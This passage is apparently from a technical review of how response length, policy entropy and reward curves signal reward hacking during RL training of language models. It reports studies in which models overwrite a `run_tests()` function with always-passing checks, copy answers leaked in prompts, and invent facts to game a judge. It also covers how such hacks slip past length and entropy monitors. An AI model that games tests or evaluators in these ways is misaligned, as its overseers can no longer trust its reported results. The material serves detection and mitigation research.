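The last step holds because advantages within a group average to zero. If right and wrong answers to each prompt have the same distribution of lengths, the expectation is also zero. The two drifts then cancel in the overall mean, even though wrong answers are getting longer. Real models share weights between responses, so the cancellation won't be exact, and in the experiment the overall mean did rise. Plotting the lengths of right and wrong answers separately is still a more direct check.

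This kind of growth isn't reward hacking, because the extra tokens earn no extra reward, so a length alarm triggered by it is a false positive. *What Broke & Why* recommends Dr. GRPO when length creeps up and accuracy doesn't. Switching may only save tokens, though, as *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) found no clear performance gain from Dr. GRPO over GRPO.

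### Longer reasoning that solves more problems

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from a base model with GRPO and rewards from automatic checks, is the best-known case of useful growth in response length. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% while its responses grew steadily longer. The longer responses included more checking of earlier steps and more attempts at alternative solutions. A longer version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1*, adds that length and accuracy both jumped at step 8,200, when the team raised the response limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. A length alarm would probably have gone off at that step, even though the cause was harmless.

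Liu and colleagues argue that GRPO's length bias may account for some of the growth in response length. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the final model, DeepSeek-R1, overthinks simple questions. Researchers test how much of its reasoning a model needs by cutting the reasoning off partway, inserting the marker that ends the thinking, and making the model answer at once.

In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the reasoning in correct responses was redundant, using four reasoning models and two mathematics benchmarks. If a correct response has $N$ reasoning steps and the model, when made to answer early, first gives the right answer after $k^*$ steps, the response's redundancy is $1-k^*/N$. Average redundancy was between 61% and 93% for every model on both benchmarks, and 69% for DeepSeek-R1 on the harder one. This measure can overstate redundancy,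 because it counts every step after the first correct forced answer as redundant, even if a later forced answer would have been wrong. QwQ-32B needed only the first step for more than half of its correct responses, so it could apparently solve many of these problems with hardly any written reasoning.

In *Concise-9B*, Lorup (2026) used a stricter definition. He forced Qwen3.5-9B to answer every 2,048 tokens and found the point after which every forced answer matched the final one. On a set of hard problems, 54% of the thinking tokens came after that point, and on a broader set 64% did. However, much of this excess can be identified only in hindsight. Stopping as soon as three forced answers in a row agreed lowered accuracy by 2.4 to 9.2 percentage points.

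Lorup then trained the model on its own shortest correct responses. On 8,983 held-out problems, the new model used 34% fewer tokens and was 82.0% accurate, compared with 82.2% for the original. But when both models could think for up to 80,000 tokens, the new model solved 25 fewer of 1,276 hard problems, mostly in competition mathematics. More than half of the original model's thinking came after its answer had settled, but some of the extra length was necessary on the hardest problems.

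Accuracy can also fall as responses lengthen even when the policy isn't exploiting the reward. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) compared policies trained with different length penalties. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the best policy scored 24.7% on AIME 2024 with about 6,600 tokens per response, while the unpenalised one scored 19.5% with over 12,000. Across their experiments, the most common answer to each problem was correct more often as length grew, but individual answers varied more. An engineer who saw length rise and accuracy fall in such a run could easily mistake the effect of this variation for reward hacking.

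### Telling the causes apart

Suppose a judge scores solutions to math problems, and the team keeps an answer key that it doesn't use in training. Between two checkpoints, the mean solution length rises from 1,000 to 1,750 tokens and accuracy rises from 40% to 42%. The judge's scores break down as follows.

| | Short responses (average 750 tokens) | Long responses (average 2,000 tokens) | Mean score |
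|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 80% of responses, score 4.75 | 20% of responses, score 6.00 | 5.00 |
| Later checkpoint | 20% of responses, score 4.85 | 80% of responses, score 6.10 | 5.85 |

Within each length bucket, the score rose by 0.10, which is only 12% of the total gain of 0.85. The other 88% came from the model writing long responses more often. This doesn't yet establish padding, because a shift towards long responses would also produce most of the gain if they really were better.

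**Correct answers per 1,000 tokens** fell from 0.40 to 0.24. This rate can also fall in a successful run, because harder problems take more tokens, so the number of extra tokens used per additional correct answer is more informative. Per 100 problems, the later checkpoint uses 75,000 more tokens and gets two more right. That is 37,500 tokens for each additional correct answer, compared with the earlier checkpoint's average of 2,500 per correct answer.

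**Accuracy when cut short.** The team stops the later policy's reasoning at 1,000 tokens and forces an answer. If accuracy falls only from 42% to 41%, most of the extra length is padding. If it falls to 25%, the policy now depends on its later tokens. That still wouldn't prove that the extra length is useful, because a policy that pads at the beginning and reasons at the end would also do badly when cut short.

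**Truncation and repetition.** The team also counts how many responses hit the length limit and how many repeat themselves. If both rates stay near zero, the policy is still writing complete answers, and the likely cause of any added length is a judge that rewards ordinary wordiness. Rising truncation can lower accuracy by itself, because a response that runs out of tokens may never reach an answer.

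Each cause should produce a different pattern of results, although several causes can act in the same run.

| | Judge scores length | Loss is lenient on long wrong answers | Longer reasoning helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward gain left at matched length | Little | Most of it | Varies |
| Accuracy as length grows | Flat or falling | Unrelated to the added length | Rising |
| Responses that lengthen | Most of them | Mainly wrong ones | Mainly those on hard problems |
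| Accuracy when cut to the earlier length | Barely falls | Barely falls | Falls clearly |

### Exploits that need less reasoning

A policy that can copy a leaked answer has no need to work the problem out, so its exploit may call for less reasoning than the task does. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, built a detector called TRACE on this idea. It cuts a response's reasoning at several points, forces an answer at each, and records the average proxy reward $\hat R$. The score is the area under the resulting curve:

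$$\text{TRACE} = \int_0^1 \mathbb{E}\big[\hat R \mid \text{first fraction } u \text{ of the reasoning}\big]\,du$$

A response scores 0.2 if it can earn the reward only after 80% of its reasoning, and 0.9 if it can earn it after 10%. The alarm threshold is the starting policy's average score.

The experiments used mathematics and coding tasks with planted loopholes. In one mathematics version, the correct answer appeared in the prompt disguised as the problem's ID number, and in another the grader accepted any negative number. In the run with leaked answers, the TRACE score of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model rose sharply once hacking began, but it stayed low in a matching run without the loophole. Response length and KL divergence changed similarly in both runs. The hacking model kept writing plausible solutions of ordinary length and switched to the leaked answer at the end, so no length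 threshold would have separated the runs.

In mathematics, TRACE reached an F1 score of nearly 1.0, a measure that accounts for both missed and false detections. A much larger language model that read the written reasoning reached about 0.7. In coding, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the language model scored below 0.1. Wang, Joshi and colleagues began the mathematics comparison only after the hacking model's reward had overtaken the clean model's, so these scores measure detection of an established hack and don't show how early TRACE could detect one.

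Ordinary overthinking is also a likely source of false alarms for TRACE. QwQ-32B's redundancy on the harder benchmark of Zhai and colleagues was 91%, which means that a correct answer, and so the reward, was usually available very early even without a planted loophole. If training increases overthinking, the TRACE score will rise in a clean run too. Wang, Joshi and colleagues suggest measuring that rise on questions known to have no loophole and adjusting the threshold, but they left this for future work.

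Some exploits visibly shorten responses. When the grader for a coding task accepted any program containing the keyword "else", a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to skip its reasoning entirely, which left no reasoning for TRACE to cut. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), response length under plain GRPO fell almost to zero as the policy learned to give terse answers that earned the outcome reward. But responses also commonly get shorter in healthy runs. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that reinforcement learning often makes responses much shorter, especially early on, while preserving or improving accuracy.

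### A teacher whose scores favoured repetition

The clearest recent case of runaway length comes from on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes responses and a teacher model scores every token. For token $y_t$ after the text $h_t$, the advantage is

$$A_t = \log\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t\mid h_t) - \log\pi_{\text{student}}(y_t\mid h_t)$$

Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, treat the teacher as an implicit reward model. With Qwen3-4B as the teacher and Qwen3-1.7B-Base as the student, training collapsed and the student produced long, repetitive text. They tested the models on competition mathematics and set a limit of 8,192 tokens during training.

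| | Accuracy | Mean tokens | Truncated | Severely repetitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 19.6% | 3,090 | 2.1% | 0% |
| Student before training | 0.2% | 1,180 | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Student after training | 5.4% | 8,160 | 99.4% | 38.0% |

The teacher almost never wrote such text itself, but it gave high scores to student responses that did, possibly because the next token in a repeated passage is easy to predict, so the teacher assigns it a high probability once the repetition has begun. The training loss converged smoothly and accuracy rose slightly, so an alarm triggered by either one getting worse would have missed the problem, which was visible in length, truncation and repetition.

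The bias was measurable before the first update. Cui and colleagues ranked the untrained student's responses by the teacher's average advantage and divided them into ten equal groups. Responses in the higher-ranked groups were longer, more repetitive and more often truncated, while correctness stayed close to zero. In a successful pairing of other models, the top groups contained shorter and more accurate responses. Training on that pairing raised accuracy from 20.9% to 37.1% and reduced mean length from 11,190 to 9,720 tokens. Truncation still rose from 12.5% to 16.5%, so a small increase is weak evidence of a hack.

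To test whether the bad responses were driving the collapse, Cui and colleagues masked truncated responses out of the loss and changed nothing else. The masked run at first followed almost the same path as the original, then recovered as the original collapsed. It averaged 13.2% accuracy on four benchmarks, compared with 10.2% without masking, even though only about a tenth of the sampled responses still contributed to training.

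### Which direction to watch

The best early warning in these studies is the correlation between reward and length before training starts. If advantages have a standard deviation of 1 and correlate with length at $r$, and lengths have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the Price equation predicts that an update of size $\eta$ changes mean length by about $\eta r\sigma$. A team can estimate $r$ from a few hundred scored responses from the starting policy. A strongly positive $r$ predicts longer responses, and checking the highest-scoring long responses against an answer key shows whether the extra length is likely to be useful. The prediction applies only to the first updates because $r$ can change as the policy does.

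Mean response length mostly rises at the same time as padding. It may rise before true performance falls, but none of these studies measured how many steps separate the two. When a model uses shortcuts such as leaked answers, length can fall or behave as it does in a clean run, so a steady length curve is not evidence that the run is clean.

An alarm on response length should detect both increases and decreases, with separate curves for right and wrong answers where a checker exists. Healthy runs will often set it off, because successful reasoning training can make responses several times longer and early training often shortens them. The alarm is most useful as a signal to run a truncation test and read sample responses, which are easy enough to repeat after every false alarm.

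## Policy entropy in runs with and without exploits

Like response length, policy entropy changes a lot in runs where nothing goes wrong. It usually falls, mostly early in training. An engineer who treats an entropy collapse as a warning of reward hacking therefore needs to know how often entropy collapses in runs without hacking.

### Entropy loss in ordinary training

In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and coding problems, without an entropy bonus or a KL penalty. In every run, entropy fell sharply at the start and kept falling towards zero. On average, 73% of the drop in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. By step 800, the figures were 94% and 93%.

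Validation accuracy $R$ followed entropy $H$ closely:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

The coefficients $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the training data. With $a=0.2$ and $b=0.7$, for example, accuracy is 37% at an entropy of 0.5 nats and 48% at 0.1 nats. It cannot pass 50%, because entropy cannot go below zero. For the Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with a typical error of about one percentage point. Three training algorithms gave the same coefficients on the same model. Cui, Zhang and colleagues don't consider the law universal, since other work with different starting models or with data from other policies found different entropy patterns.

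The law could provide a better warning sign than entropy alone. If a policy's entropy falls because it is learning an exploit, its accuracy on held-out problems should be lower than the fitted curve predicts. In the example above, a policy with 0.1 nats of entropy and 40% accuracy would be eight points below the curve, far more than the usual error. This use of the law is untested, because Cui, Zhang and colleagues chose automatically checkable tasks to avoid reward hacking. It also requires a held-out check that the policy can't exploit.

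### How advantages change entropy

The cause of the decline is a covariance. Take a single choice among tokens with probabilities $\pi_a$ and logits $z_a$. If an update changes the logits by small amounts $\Delta z_a$, the entropy changes by

$$\Delta H \approx -\sum_a \pi_a\,(\log\pi_a + H)\,\Delta z_a = -\,\mathrm{Cov}(\log\pi_a,\ \Delta z_a)$$

The last step holds because the average of $\log\pi_a$ is $-H$. Under the natural policy gradient, a rescaled form of the ordinary update, each logit moves in proportion to its token's advantage $A_a$, so

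$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(\log\pi_a,\ A_a)$$

The plain policy gradient has $\pi_a A_a$ in place of $A_a$. In both cases, entropy falls when the tokens that already have high probability are the ones with high advantages.

Suppose a policy picks one token 90% of the time and another 10%. If only the common token earns a reward of 1, the advantages (before dividing by the standard deviation) are +0.1 and −0.9. The covariance is then 0.198, and a step of $\eta=0.1$ lowers the entropy by about 0.02 nats. If only the rare token earns the reward, the covariance is −0.198 and the entropy rises by about the same amount.

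In a Qwen2.5-7B run, the measured covariance and the entropy lost at each step followed similar curves. The covariance stayed positive and was larger on easy problems, where the policy's preferred answers are more often right.

The formula does not depend on how a response got its advantage. Reinforcing a frequent exploit lowers entropy just as reinforcing a frequent correct answer does. Reinforcing a rare exploit raises entropy slightly, as the two-behaviour model also predicts.

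A few tokens account for much of the effect. At the first training step, the 0.02% of tokens with the highest values had an average covariance term of 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens. Cui, Zhang and colleagues used this to design two remedies:

- **Clip-Cov** randomly selects a small fraction of the high-covariance tokens, 0.02% of all tokens in the main experiments, and drops them from the update.
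- **KL-Cov** keeps the highest-covariance tokens in the update but penalises them for moving away from the policy that generated the batch.

A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 38.6% accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks with plain GRPO, 40.4% with Clip-Cov and 40.6% with KL-Cov. A 32-billion-parameter model averaged 45.8%, 50.3% and 52.2% respectively. When the baseline's entropy had levelled off, entropy under KL-Cov was still more than ten times higher. But Cui, Zhang and colleagues found no relationship between the entropy level they maintained and the model's performance.

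### False alarms from entropy collapse

An alarm that fires when entropy has lost most of its starting value would have fired in all 11 of these runs. Accuracy rose in all of them, so each alarm would have been a false warning of falling performance.

Suppose one run in ten develops a hack and entropy collapses in every run that does. If entropy also collapses in every clean run, the chance of a hack after a collapse is still 10%, so the collapse is useless as a warning. For that chance to reach 50%, entropy would have to collapse in only one clean run in nine. The experiments above suggest that the real rate is far higher when nothing is done to keep entropy from collapsing.

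Training settings also affect entropy. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examined the upper and lower limits on how far an update can change a token's probability. Clipping at the upper limit lowered entropy, and clipping at the lower limit raised it. Both effects appeared even when rewards were random, so that no behaviour, including an exploit, could earn more than another.

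Absolute entropy levels don't transfer well between runs either. The model in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) started training at 0.37 nats. In an agent run that *What Broke & Why* describes as healthy, Clip-Cov kept the decline in entropy slow, from about 0.73 to 0.64. In *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025), entropy at step 2,000 was 0.34 with plain GRPO and 0.17 with a method that earned slightly higher rewards, so an alarm set at 0.2 nats would have flagged the better run.

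*Headroom-Drift Replay* (2026) lists entropy collapse alongside reward hacking among the common late failures of GRPO, and calls collapse a practical indicator of broader training failure. It argues that an overly concentrated policy makes further training brittle even while the score improves. Entropy collapsed later in the paper's runs that reused old rollouts, but the paper does not treat the delay alone as evidence of more stable learning.

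*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared several GRPO variants and found that entropy collapse and training failure do not always occur together. One variant, GTPO, drove entropy almost to zero early in training but still reached final accuracies of 61% and 71% on the MATH500 benchmark with models of 3 and 7 billion parameters. In a 7-billion-parameter run with Clip-Cov, which is meant to prevent entropy collapse, accuracy fell from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000. Responses grew to the length limit as accuracy fell, and the share with a properly marked final answer dropped from 95.2% to 1.0%. Counting truncated and unmarked answers would have identified this failure directly.

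*Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes an "entropy explosion" after which the model's text became meaningless. An alarm on entropy therefore needs an upper limit as well as a lower one, though crossing either limit does not show that the model has found an exploit.

Falling entropy can itself be the hack when the reward is computed from the model's own predictions. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) tested such rewards, including one based on token-level entropy. A policy can maximise this kind of reward by writing text that is easy for it to predict. In one run, accuracy peaked at 16.6% around step 30 and then fell to 13.9%, while responses grew to about 8,100 tokens and entropy approached zero. A KL penalty did not prevent the collapse. Entropy in a run like this is nearly a direct measure of the proxy reward, so it is worth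 monitoring closely.

### Whether low entropy traps a policy in an exploit

Low entropy could plausibly stop a policy from abandoning an exploit it has already learned. It does not cause a policy to discover an exploit, and if anything it makes discovery less likely, because a policy that rarely varies its answers samples few new ones.

While the loophole is open, reward does little to move the policy away from the exploit, whatever its entropy, because an exploit and a correct solution to the same problem earn the same reward. Entropy matters once the developers close the loophole. Suppose the exploit now earns nothing, and the policy still solves the problem correctly in 5% of rollouts. A group of 16 then contains at least one correct solution 56% of the time, and GRPO can reinforce it. If that rate has fallen to 0.1%, only 1.6% of groups contain one. In the other groups every rollout earns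 zero, so GRPO gets no learning signal from them and doesn't discourage the exploit.

What matters here is the entropy of the choice between cheating and solving, which barely affects the token average.

A good test would record entropy before and after reward hacking begins in a run with a planted exploit, then repeat the run while keeping entropy from falling. Closing the loophole partway through both runs would show which policy returns to honest solutions sooner. If Clip-Cov were used to maintain entropy, the test would need a control, because Clip-Cov also drops gradients. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* used such a control in another context, dropping the same proportion of tokens but choosing them at random from those with positive advantages. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have run the whole test, though several provide parts of it.

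*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) trained agents in small grid worlds designed to expose unsafe behaviour, and used entropy bonuses to try to fix their failure to explore alternatives. Small bonuses did not visibly change the training curves, while a coefficient of 0.1 produced incoherent text. Cui, Zhang and colleagues found a similarly narrow range. A coefficient of 0.001 barely affected entropy, 0.01 made it explode, and 0.005 kept it stable but did not beat the other baselines.

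According to the grid-world paper, token-level bonuses failed because they encourage local variation in wording, while these tasks require the agent to commit to a different course of action. Escaping an exploit probably requires the same thing. The failed bonuses are therefore weak evidence against lock-in, since they may never have increased variety in the agent's courses of action.

Khalifa and colleagues compared two hacking models at different sampling temperatures. One model was trained on example solutions before reinforcement learning. It cheated in 96.3% of responses when it always chose the most probable token and in 85.0% at a temperature of 1, and its only exploit was to make the checking function return True. Khalifa and colleagues interpret this as a form of mode collapse around the hack. The other model, which learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, was much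 less sensitive to temperature.

But when 85% of responses cheat, a group of 16 still has a 93% chance of containing at least one that doesn't, although that response might be wrong. The comparison also describes models after training, so it can't show whether the concentration came before the hacking or resulted from it.

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) observed policies that abandoned an exploit when it failed and later returned to it in a form that worked. They gave two models of 3 to 4 billion parameters write access to the test function in a coding task. During roughly the first ten steps, the models often rewrote the tests, but their own solutions failed the new versions. Between about steps 10 and 25, they mostly tried to solve the problems. They then went back to rewriting the tests, replacing the checks with print statements that always passed. The pattern appeared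 in all five random seeds for both models.

The supply of honest reward had a large effect on the return to hacking. On easier problems, one of the models kept solving them and never went back to hacking. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct rollouts could contribute to each update, hacking returned sooner under lower limits. The policies left the exploit when it earned no reward and came back when it did, so reward can explain both changes without entropy. The policies also left the exploit within the first 25 steps, which is weak evidence about how a policy would behave after using a successful exploit for hundreds of steps.

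In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) argue that policies that start with low entropy are easier to hack. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on preference pairs, using three strengths of a constraint that keeps the model close to the reference policy, then optimised each version against three small reward models. As the constraint got stronger, their measure of cumulative hacking damage rose from 31 to 43 to 146.

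The entropy measurements don't support the proposed cause. All three policies started at 0.81 to 0.82 nats, and the one with the most damage gained a little entropy during training. The theory is also inconsistent, because the proposition states that a stronger constraint lowers entropy, while the proof sketch implies that it raises entropy. With only three conditions, the ordering by damage could have many other explanations.

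The best support for the general idea of lock-in comes from tasks with no planted loophole. *EPO* (2025) trained agents on long text-based tasks and found that they did worse with an entropy bonus that shrank over time than with a constant one. The paper concludes that too little early exploration locked the agent into poor strategies from which it could not recover. However, the evidence for this is only a gap between two schedules. Restoring the bonus late in the weaker run would have tested the claim about recovery more directly.

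*Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) studied agents that can call tools to inspect parts of an image. Under plain training, tool use fell from 20% to 2%. A bonus for calling tools raised it to 100% but barely improved accuracy, so the policy learned to collect the bonus without benefiting much from the tools. Training with an entropy bonus gave the best accuracy, even though the resulting policy also rarely used tools by the end. Exploration early in a run can evidently improve the final policy even after the exploratory behaviour has disappeared.

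### Exploration that finds exploits sooner

The same exploration can lead a policy to a loophole. In the runs of Deng and colleagues, extra rollouts per prompt could make takeover happen earlier. Extra rollouts add attempts without adding entropy, but the number of attempts and the entropy both affect how soon a rare exploit first appears in a batch. The records of their 325 runs cover rollouts, rewards and hack labels but not entropy, so we can't use them to separate the two effects.

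*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) gives more direct evidence that a policy must encounter a loophole before it can learn to use it. The experiments trained policies against flawed language-model judges and recorded each type of wrong answer, or pattern, that the judge accepted. A pattern's onset was the first of two consecutive evaluations in which its share of answers was at least five percentage points above its starting level. Across 462 patterns, none with a pre-training exposure score below 1.92 reached onset within 300 steps. Nine patterns on hard problems scored above that level but didn't reach onset, because the policy learned another pattern with higher exposure instead.

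A remedy for entropy collapse could therefore speed up an exploit, and Clip-Cov might do so through the tokens it drops. A token's covariance term is its log-probability minus the batch average, multiplied by its advantage minus the average advantage. If entropy is 0.37 nats, even a token with probability 1 is only about 0.37 above the average log-probability. With eight rollouts and a pass-or-fail reward, the largest possible advantage is 2.65, so when advantages average about zero, that token's term stays just under 1, Clip-Cov's lower bound for dropping a token. At that entropy, the dropped tokens must therefore be almost entirely unlikely choices in unsuccessful responses.

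Dropping these tokens slows the fall in probability of choices that have failed so far. Some of these choices will be promising approaches to hard problems, and others could be early failed attempts at an exploit, like those Wu and Tang observed. It is unknown whether this makes hacking start earlier in practice, but a team that adds an entropy control should not assume that it also reduces hacking.

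### Template collapse at healthy entropy

Entropy can also stay high while the policy's outputs stop depending on the prompt. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues call this template collapse. For example, an agent solving box-pushing puzzles might word its plan differently each time, even though none of the plans depend on where the boxes are.

Let $X$ be the input and $Z$ the reasoning. The total variety of reasoning splits into two parts:

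$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z\mid X)$$

The usual entropy curve tracks conditional entropy, $H(Z\mid X)$, which is the variety of reasoning for a given input. Mutual information, $I(X;Z)$, measures how much one can infer about the input from the reasoning. Suppose a batch has eight equally likely inputs and the policy has four equally likely plans for each, with no plan shared between inputs. The conditional entropy is $\log 4$, or 1.39 nats, and the mutual information is $\log 8$, or 2.08 nats. If the policy then starts using the same four plans for every input, the mutual information falls to zero, but the conditional entropy stays at 1.39 nats, so the entropy curve does not move.

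To estimate mutual information during training, Wang, Gui and colleagues calculate how probable each piece of reasoning would be under every prompt in the batch. They then count how often the prompt that produced it gives it the highest probability. With 64 prompts, fully templated reasoning would match its own prompt 1.6% of the time. The calculation reuses the training rollouts and needs no other model.

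In their runs without a countermeasure, this score declined well before task success did, while conditional entropy stayed high. Across runs with different entropy bonuses, KL penalties and filters, the best version of the mutual-information measure had a rank correlation of +0.39 with task success, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for the entropy measures.

The paper attributes template collapse to the weak reward gradients that come with low reward variance within prompts. Reward variance had a rank correlation of 0.63 with task reward, but only −0.14 with conditional entropy and 0.12 with response length. The square of −0.14 is about 0.02, so the ranking by entropy accounts for roughly 2% of the variation in the ranking by reward variance. An engineer can therefore infer almost nothing from a healthy entropy curve about whether the rewards still distinguish good rollouts from bad ones.

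A rank correlation can be near zero even when both very low and very high entropy are bad, and pushing entropy too high did cause performance to collapse in these experiments. The 0.63 correlation may be partly mechanical, because the variance of a pass-or-fail reward rises with the success rate until that rate reaches one half.

A more direct test sorted the prompts at each step by reward variance and trained four runs, each on one quarter of them.

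| Prompts used for training | Task success | Mutual-information score | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest reward variance | 21.1% | 0.95 | 2.02 |
| Second quarter | 19.5% | 0.93 | 1.53 |
| Third quarter | 10.7% | 0.81 | 1.41 |
| Lowest reward variance | 11.0% | 0.73 | 1.87 |

The second-best run succeeded almost twice as often as the run with the lowest reward variance but had lower entropy, so an engineer choosing the run with higher entropy would have picked the worse of the two. The mutual-information score separated the two successful runs from the two unsuccessful ones.

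Template collapse differs from reward hacking because the agents did worse at the task and earned no extra reward. The mutual-information score might still respond to some hacks. A fake `run_tests()` function that works for every problem contains little information about any one of them, so responses built around it should be harder to match to their prompts. But the score is averaged over a batch, so it would give little warning before a hack took over. It could also miss an exploit that copies a leaked answer, since each response would still depend on its own prompt.

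## Reward curves in runs with a planted loophole

Most runs in the entropy studies had no known exploit, so nobody could match a change in a curve to the start of hacking. Researchers solve this by building an environment with a known exploit and training on a score that the exploit can raise. They also run a hidden check on every rollout and keep its result out of training. Comparing the score with the hidden check gives the share of rollouts that hack at each training step.

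### Labelling every rollout

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on 992 LeetCode problems with the `run_tests()` loophole. Code earned a reward of 0.5 for compiling and 3 more for passing whichever version of `run_tests()` the grader called. A hidden check then ran the real tests and gave each response one of five labels.

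| Label | Overwrites `run_tests()` | Passes its own version | Passes the real tests | Reward if it compiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | No | – | Yes | 3.5 |
| Correct with attempted hack | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3.5 |
| Reward hack | Yes | Yes | No | 3.5 |
| Attempted hack | Yes | No | Either | 0.5 |
| Incorrect | No | – | No | 0.5 |

Training uses only the last column, where a hack and a correct answer look identical.

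Wong and colleagues count a run as hacking once hacks outnumber correct answers. All ten of their runs on the standard problems reached that point within 400 steps. In *Steering RL Training*, an earlier version of the project, hacking took over within about 80 to 100 steps. The trained models overwrote the tests in about 93% of held-out responses, a total made up of the 79% classed as hacks and another 14% that also solved the problem. Models trained with the loophole closed almost never hacked, which suggests that the behaviour came from the reward rather than from a misreading of the prompt.

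### Reward, correct answers and hacks around onset

The table roughly reconstructs a typical run from the published figures. The model solved about 20% of the training problems at the start and about 35% when hacking broke out. If every response compiles, mean reward is 0.5 plus three times the pass rate. The table assumes that the first hacks replace only failures, and its last row uses the held-out results from the earlier version.

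| Point in the run | Correct | Hacks | Mean reward | Variance of the pass-or-fail result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 0% | 1.10 | 0.16 |
| Just before hacking breaks out | 35% | 0% | 1.55 | 0.23 |
| Onset | 35% | 35% | 2.60 | 0.21 |
| After takeover | 14% | 79% | 3.29 | 0.07 |

Mean reward rises throughout the run, so an engineer who watched only that curve would think the run was very successful. The share of correct answers may not fall before onset, so it is a late signal even for a team that can measure it. The most useful curve is the share of responses that define `run_tests()`. It includes failed attempts and correct answers with rigged tests, so it can rise before the hack share does, but plotting it requires knowing about the loophole.

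True performance can also fall from the first step if the policy already uses the exploit when training starts. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports five short GRPO runs in which 69.5% of responses passed the tests at the start but only 30.5% were correct. By the end, 99.4% passed and 2.2% were correct. Hacks already made up 39% of responses before the first update, so these runs had no period without hacking in which a warning could have appeared.

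Hacking a biased judge produces similar curves, usually more slowly. Wang, Hao and colleagues added 0.5 to a judge's score whenever a response contained a planted feature, such as praise for itself, and recorded the score without the bonus as the clean reward. Hacking began between steps 68 and 478 in six of their eight settings. In those six, the training reward kept rising while the clean reward fell or levelled off. On a health benchmark, the untrained model scored 42.8 and a model trained without the bonus scored 47.4. Models that learned to exploit the judge scored between 36.1 and 44.4, so some still improved on the untrained model, but by less than the model trained without the bonus.

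The judge experiments also show how uncertain an onset can be. Wang, Hao and colleagues estimated the onset in each run with twelve pairs of thresholds and used the most common estimate. For a bias towards a particular format, the estimates ranged from step 301 to step 443, so an alarm at step 300 would have a lead time of anywhere from 1 to 143 steps.

The odds ratio between using the planted feature and doing the task well predicted the order in which these runs began to hack. It was measured in the first 60 steps, before any of them had started. In both datasets, features that appeared more often alongside good work took over sooner. A possible reason, based on the Price equation, is that training spreads whatever occurs in rewarded responses. But this evidence comes from only six runs, and a team would need to know which feature to count before it could use this measurement.

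In another environment, even the intended measure of performance improved during hacking. Wong and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B for short biographies and scored them on detail, factual correctness and quality. The planted flaw was that the reward counted detail twice. The model learned to invent specific facts, which raised the detail score from 0.30 to 0.96 and lowered correctness from 0.23 to 0.11. The intended total, which weights the three scores equally, still rose from 0.96 to 1.46. Plotting each score separately would have revealed the drop in correctness that both totals hid.

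### Runs that hack late or never

When hacking starts varies between seeds and training recipes, as Deng and colleagues also found, partly because of differences in problem difficulty. When Wong and colleagues used an easier problem set, on which the model started at 49% instead of 20%, the model hacked in only 60% of runs, and hacking started about 70 steps later on average. Doubling these runs to 800 steps barely changed the results, so the clean runs were not just slow to hack. The clean runs are valuable for testing alarms because the policy didn't exploit the loophole even though it was available.

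Making the reward proportional to the number of tests passed lengthened the interval between the first hack and the breakout. The difference in when the first hack appeared was small and not statistically significant. Wong and colleagues found that the first 50 hacks earned smaller advantages under this reward, which fits the GRPO formula. If one response in a group of sixteen gets full marks by hacking, while eight honest responses pass 60% of the tests and seven pass none, the hack's advantage is +1.91. That is about half the +3.87 it would get if the other fifteen all scored zero.

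### Failed attempts as a warning

In Wu and Tang's experiments, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B tried to rewrite the tests, stopped at about step 10, and produced working exploits from about step 25. The rewards were the same as in the Qwen runs.

One of the failed rewrites, at step 5, was in a response to a problem about whether two strings are one edit apart. The response contained three assertions, one of which stated the wrong answer, and earned only the 0.5 for compiling.

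By the end of training, Phi hacked 99.9% of test problems and Llama hacked 78.9%. With the real tests restored, Phi solved 1.2% and Llama solved 1.9%, compared with 15.2% and 6.8% when trained without write access.

The failed attempts to rewrite `run_tests()` came roughly 15 to 25 steps before successful hacking. Mean reward couldn't reveal them, because a failed rewrite earns the same 0.5 as an ordinary wrong answer. A text search for new definitions of `run_tests()` would have found them immediately. But an engineer who plotted the number of rewrites would have then seen it fall for about 15 steps, and could easily have concluded that the problem had gone away.

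It is also unclear whether the early rewrites were attempts to cheat. Programmers normally write assertions for their own code, and the example from step 5 looks more like a mistaken test than a rigged one. But the rewrites did show that the policy could reach the evaluator, which is reason enough to fix the environment.

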